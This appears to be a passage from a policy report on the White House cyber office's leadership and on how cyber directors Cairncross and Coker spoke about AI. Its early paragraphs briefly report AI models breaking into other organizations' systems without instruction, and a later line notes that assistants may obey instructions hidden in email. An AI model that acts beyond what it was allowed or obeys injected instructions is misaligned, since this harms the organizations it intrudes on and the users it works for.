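ONCD has a consulting role in the clearinghouse and the model reviews, and its leadership is unsettled. When Sean Cairncross left in November 2026, Matishak (2026), in *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*, reported that Kirsten Davies would be acting director. Within days, DiMolfetta (2026), in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*, wrote that Clayton would instead run the office temporarily while Davies sought Senate confirmation. Cairncross's statements in the weeks before he left are still the clearest guide to the office's position.

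At a cybersecurity conference in September 2026, Cairncross said that the United States and its allies were "buying time for our systems to become more secure." He argued that AI progress is exponential, so a country that falls behind will struggle to catch up (CyberScoop, *Governments ‘buying time’ in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says*). In his view, the government therefore had to let companies move fast while keeping the technology away from adversaries. Later that month he urged chief executives to monitor the AI agents they use in critical infrastructure (Starks, 2026, *US is looking to weave AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity*). On October 1 he warned against overregulating AI (Starks, 2026, *National cyber director*).

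Cairncross also said that AI, in finding flaws and writing code, had "dragged to the surface" problems that organizations had neglected for decades, rather than creating new ones. He was largely right about software flaws, since most of those now being found were there all along. His claim is less true of AI agents that break into systems without being instructed to. In the week of his speech, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in which one of its models had broken into other organizations' systems. Better passwords and faster patching only partly address that problem.

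His main argument depends on how defenders use the time. If adversaries get equally strong models a year later, the delay will have helped only the systems that defenders have patched by then. At the same conference, CISA director Nick Andersen more bluntly called for "very serious, very significant changes in quick succession."

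## How did Coker present the report, and what did he say about AI?

Coker presented the posture report mainly as an account of how much the government had done. In public he talked at length about China, insecure software and the shortage of cyber workers, but he usually mentioned AI only briefly or not at all. His fullest known remarks on what AI could do for cybersecurity date from November 2023, when he was still a nominee.

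### From the preview to the exit speech

MeriTalk wrote that Coker had teased the report in February 2024. His main speech that month was on February 7 to the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association. According to Cybersecurity Dive, he warned that Chinese hackers wanted to be able to hamper the American military early in a war, and said the private sector and the American people were "on the front lines." Nextgov/FCW's *White House to release memory-safe code guidance in coming weeks* (2024) quoted him complaining that developers had been "slow to adopt" memory-safe languages and promising a paper on the subject.

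The speech was short on specifics except about software, according to The Record's *Coker*. None of the three outlets reported remarks on AI. Coker did ask the executives how to ensure that "the amazing technologies you all create" were a source of strength and not just a vulnerability, which could cover AI as well as their other products.

On May 7, the day of the release, Coker issued a statement calling the report the first government-produced, national-level account of American cybersecurity. He said the country had made progress but still faced daunting threats. The passages MeriTalk quoted do not mention AI. ONCD's fact sheet, which the White House (2024) posted, covers AI in one sentence, stating that its evolution in 2023 brought "opportunities and challenges for cyber risk management at scale." That sentence would fit almost any new technology, whereas those on the other four trends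 describe what attackers were doing or what tools they could buy.

That afternoon Coker gave a keynote with Sue Gordon, a former principal deputy director of national intelligence, at the RSA Conference, a large cybersecurity gathering in San Francisco. TechTarget's *White House* (2024) reported that he called the cyber threats to critical infrastructure "severe and not going away." He said officials had graded themselves and found good progress, but had to do more. He also asked how to move the cost of insecure software from users to the companies that write it, and what to do about the "awful lot of legacy code that's going to be vulnerable." The report he had just released suggested that AI tools might someday rewrite old code in safer languages, but TechTarget does not report that he mentioned this.

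At a press roundtable the same day, Coker defended his office's record after a year of changing leaders. According to The Record, he argued that the national strategy and the documents that followed would not exist without ONCD, and called that output "phenomenal." The Record's account does not mention AI either.

Coker may have discussed AI at the conference without these news stories reporting it, since reporters choose what seems newsworthy. No public transcript of the keynote appears to exist. The session page, RSA Conference's *The State of Our Cyber Is Strong*, offers members a recording, and its abstract covers coordination and policy but does not mention AI. The White House list of Coker's remarks has no entries between March 20 and May 22.

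If Coker discussed AI, his remarks made little impression at an event where many others discussed it. In *I host the world's largest cybersecurity conference*, written before the event, conference chairman Thompson (2024) named AI risks and deepfakes among security experts' top concerns. A keynote panel included attackers' use of AI to speed up exploitation among the five most dangerous new attack techniques, according to SANS Institute's *Understanding the Latest Cyber Threats* (2024). ABI Research noted that Secretary of State Antony Blinken also stressed AI in his keynote.

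On May 22, Coker presented the report again in Washington, at an event held by Auburn University's McCrary Institute. In the prepared text, which the White House (2024) posted, he said the nation's posture "has improved and will continue to do so" and repeated the 92% figure. He covered all five trends in one sentence, which ended with "the power of artificial intelligence." He described the other four as evolving, persisting or growing problems, but did not indicate whether AI's power worried or encouraged him. The rest of the speech does not mention AI.

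Much of the speech was about what he called coherence, meaning that laws, presidential orders, budgets and task lists should reinforce one another. His examples included $25 million that the Environmental Protection Agency had requested for overseeing the security of water systems, and another $25 million for grants to utilities. AI policy was not very coherent by that standard, because it had a presidential order but the plan Coker was presenting contained no AI tasks. McAdory (2024) reported in *National cyber director discusses National Cybersecurity Strategy Implementation Plan* that, in the conversation after the speech, Coker worried that the public did not grasp the threat from China, again without mentioning AI.

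Coker gave his exit speech on January 7, 2025, at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute. He said the posture report gives "a clear accounting" of how the government performed against the goals and deadlines in its implementation plan (transcript in FDD, *Cyber Strategies and Successes*, 2025). That fairly describes the report's progress table, but Congress had also asked for an account of threats and emerging technologies.

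Coker went through five hard problems that ONCD had taken on: memory safety, the security of internet routing, software liability, duplicative regulation and the need for workers. On routing, he said that federal civilian agencies had gone in a year from having a quarter of their internet addresses ready for a more secure system to having about 90% covered by the necessary agreement. He mentioned AI once, saying that partnerships would be needed for further problems "like the challenges posed by A.I. and quantum computing." He had already discussed quantum computing separately as his example of an emerging threat. The question period covered China, budgets, hiring and local government, but not AI. Defense One's *US has ‘a lot of work to do’ on network defenses* (2025) led with his view that ONCD needed more influence over federal cyber budgets.

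### Where he said more about AI

Coker said the most about AI at his confirmation hearing on November 2, 2023. When a senator asked about it, he admitted that he had not finished reading the president's AI order, which was three days old. According to The Record's *Hearing on national cyber director nominee sticks to familiar questions*, he called AI crucial for turning "mountains of data" into intelligence that people could act on in time. He said AI "can and must support cybersecurity" in this area, but also had "other sides that we need to be concerned about."

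Coker described a use of AI close to the network monitoring in the posture report. But he said AI "can and must" help, whereas ONCD wrote six months later that it "could eventually" do so. The difference may mean little, since a nominee answering a senator speaks more loosely than an office drafting a report for Congress. Coker also came from the CIA and the National Security Agency, where sifting huge amounts of data is a central task. In The Record's account, he did not say which "other sides" he meant.

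In July 2024, seven months into the job, Coker told CyberScoop that people could contribute to cybersecurity without a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and that such degrees would become even less necessary as AI grew (*Coker's top priorities*). He had wanted to widen hiring before he linked the idea to AI, and *White House pick for US cyber director spotlights hiring outside STEM* (Weisner, 2023) covered the same theme at his confirmation hearing.

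The prediction has only partly held up. AI tools let people with little training do more, but the backlog of software flaws found by AI has increased the need for skilled reviewers. Those reviewers need deep technical knowledge but not necessarily a degree, and Coker mainly complained about employers who treat a degree as proof of skill.

Coker (2024) did not discuss AI in his prepared opening remarks at DEF CON, the hacker convention in Las Vegas, on August 10, 2024, although DARPA was holding the semifinal of its AI Cyber Challenge there that weekend. He talked about memory safety, internet routing and the small groups of volunteers who maintain vital open-source software. He also announced a project to find out how much open-source software runs in the control systems of critical infrastructure. AI tools that find and repair flaws in such software would have fit in easily. The remarks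 introduced a longer conversation, so AI may have come up later.

In Singapore that October, Coker listed routing security, memory-safe software and preparing for a "post-quantum future" as technical challenges that required a global response (White House, 2024). The posted text also mentions disinformation campaigns, but not AI.

Coker made his strongest public statement on AI's importance in a farewell article two days before the administration ended. He wrote that innovations in cyber, AI and uncrewed military platforms had brought America into a "new strategic demesne" (an old word for a domain), and urged the country to address these opportunities and threats "now" (Coker, 2025). He then returned to China, infrastructure and the needs of local governments. He recommended giving cybersecurity higher priority and more money, but proposed nothing specific to AI. He did not mention the order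 on using AI for cyber defense that Biden had signed two days earlier.

Coker has been Maryland's secretary of commerce since February 2025, and in that job AI has mostly come up as an economic matter. He told Technical.ly that year that the state wanted its universities to focus more on quantum computing, AI and cybersecurity. He also belongs to the governor's AI subcabinet, according to Maryland State Archives' *Department of Commerce*.

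### "Threat- and technology-agnostic"

Coker may have said so little about AI because he saw the National Cybersecurity Strategy as independent of any particular technology. At the FDD event, answering a question about threats from China and from criminals, he said that the strategy was, fortunately, "threat- and technology-agnostic." He compared it to a building code, since a city needs firefighters but also needs rules that make buildings less likely to burn. The prepared text, from the White House (2025), describes a strategy "not based on any single threat" but on securing the foundations of the digital world. Coker was not talking about AI in these remarks, so their connection to his approach to AI is only an inference.

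Mark Montgomery, who moderated the event and had been executive director of the Solarium Commission, explained the reasoning. A network that is better protected against Chinese intruders is also better protected against ransomware gangs and Russian, Iranian and North Korean hackers. Defenses can also work regardless of which tools attackers use. If a bank's employees need a physical security key as well as a password, a stolen password isn't enough to log in, whether a person or an LLM wrote the phishing message that captured it. An AI system that searches memory-safe code for memory flaws will find few or none. A small water utility can work through a short list of basic defenses, but it can't make a new plan every time a better AI model comes out.

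Coker kept to this approach after leaving office. *U.S. Cyber Defense Starts with Defining Standards and Driving Collaboration*, a 2025 Cipher Brief opinion piece listed under his name on the site's *Harry Coker Jr* page, proposes that government and insurers set minimum standards for each infrastructure sector. A water utility that fell short could lose its cyber insurance. The piece does not mention AI. Atlantic Council's *Cybersecurity Strategy for the United States Part 2 Scaling* (2026) also starts from the basics. It puts secure code for critical infrastructure first and recommends formal methods, which use mathematical proof to show that a program does what its specification requires. Coker had also championed formal methods, and joked at DEF CON that the White House's endorsement of them had become "a bit of a meme."

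The main argument against a technology-agnostic strategy is that many basic defenses work only if they are in place before attackers are ready. Suppose a hospital installs software updates once a month, so a new update waits 15 days on average. If attackers need a month to work out how to exploit the flaw that the update fixes, the hospital is always in time. If AI cuts their work to one day, the hospital is exposed for an average of about two weeks per update, even though it follows its policy. The SANS panel had raised faster exploitation at the same conference where Coker presented the report. Two years later, TechTarget's *At RSAC 2026, AI optimism and anxiety* (2026) described the harshest critics of AI as warning of attackers who find and exploit flaws "at machine speed," though TechTarget thought the truth lay somewhere in the middle.

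Defenders also have to protect new AI tools, such as assistants that may obey instructions hidden in an email. Limiting what an assistant is allowed to do is a basic precaution that reduces the damage, but someone first has to realize that the assistant needs limits.

ONCD was not agnostic about every technology, since its priorities for the coming year included quantum-resistant encryption. It had good reason to treat quantum computing differently from AI, because quantum computing threatens encryption itself, whereas AI mostly helps attackers get past defenses that are weak or late. But late defenses are a serious weakness when so many organizations patch slowly. The agnostic approach is sound for choosing which defenses to build, but it is a poor guide to how quickly organizations must act, which is where AI makes the most difference.

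Coker recognized part of this problem at FDD, where he said that helping state and local governments would require a way to scale up defense as attackers had scaled up offense. He suggested shared services and did not mention AI's role in either attack or defense.

### How others received the report

Politicians mostly welcomed the report as a sign of good management. Bennie Thompson and Eric Swalwell, senior Democrats on the House Homeland Security Committee, said better coordination was producing better policy and praised Coker's commitment to continuity, according to the committee's Democrats. MeriTalk quoted Representative Gerry Connolly, who was pleased that ONCD had finished or was finishing "all 36 initiatives" in the first plan, although that plan had 69.

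At least one speaker at the RSA Conference was skeptical of the message of coherence. Alex Stamos of the security firm SentinelOne said in another session that half the administration saw hacked companies as victims and the other half treated them as criminals, TechTarget reported. That made it hard for a company to know whom to ask for help. He was criticizing the administration in general rather than the report, but a table of completed tasks does not show that the administration treats hacked companies consistently.

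*White House Releases Report on US Cybersecurity Posture* (2024), by the law firm Jenner & Block, called the report "largely retrospective" and an index of the past year's federal initiatives. The firm also saw an increased focus on quantum computing and AI. For AI, that increase is in the report's discussion, not in the work it plans.

The warmest review of the AI passage came in an opinion column, The Cipher Brief's *Unpacking the National Cyber Director's Posture Report*, which called the treatment of AI and quantum computing "particularly insightful." The column warned that adversaries could use AI to "automate and scale their attacks," a good point that ONCD had not made. It also said AI could make risk assessment more accurate and incident response more effective, which ONCD had not specifically predicted. It recommended that future editions look harder at lagging sectors such as water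 and agriculture, and said this one should have paid more attention to the countries that shelter ransomware gangs, but it did not ask for more on AI.
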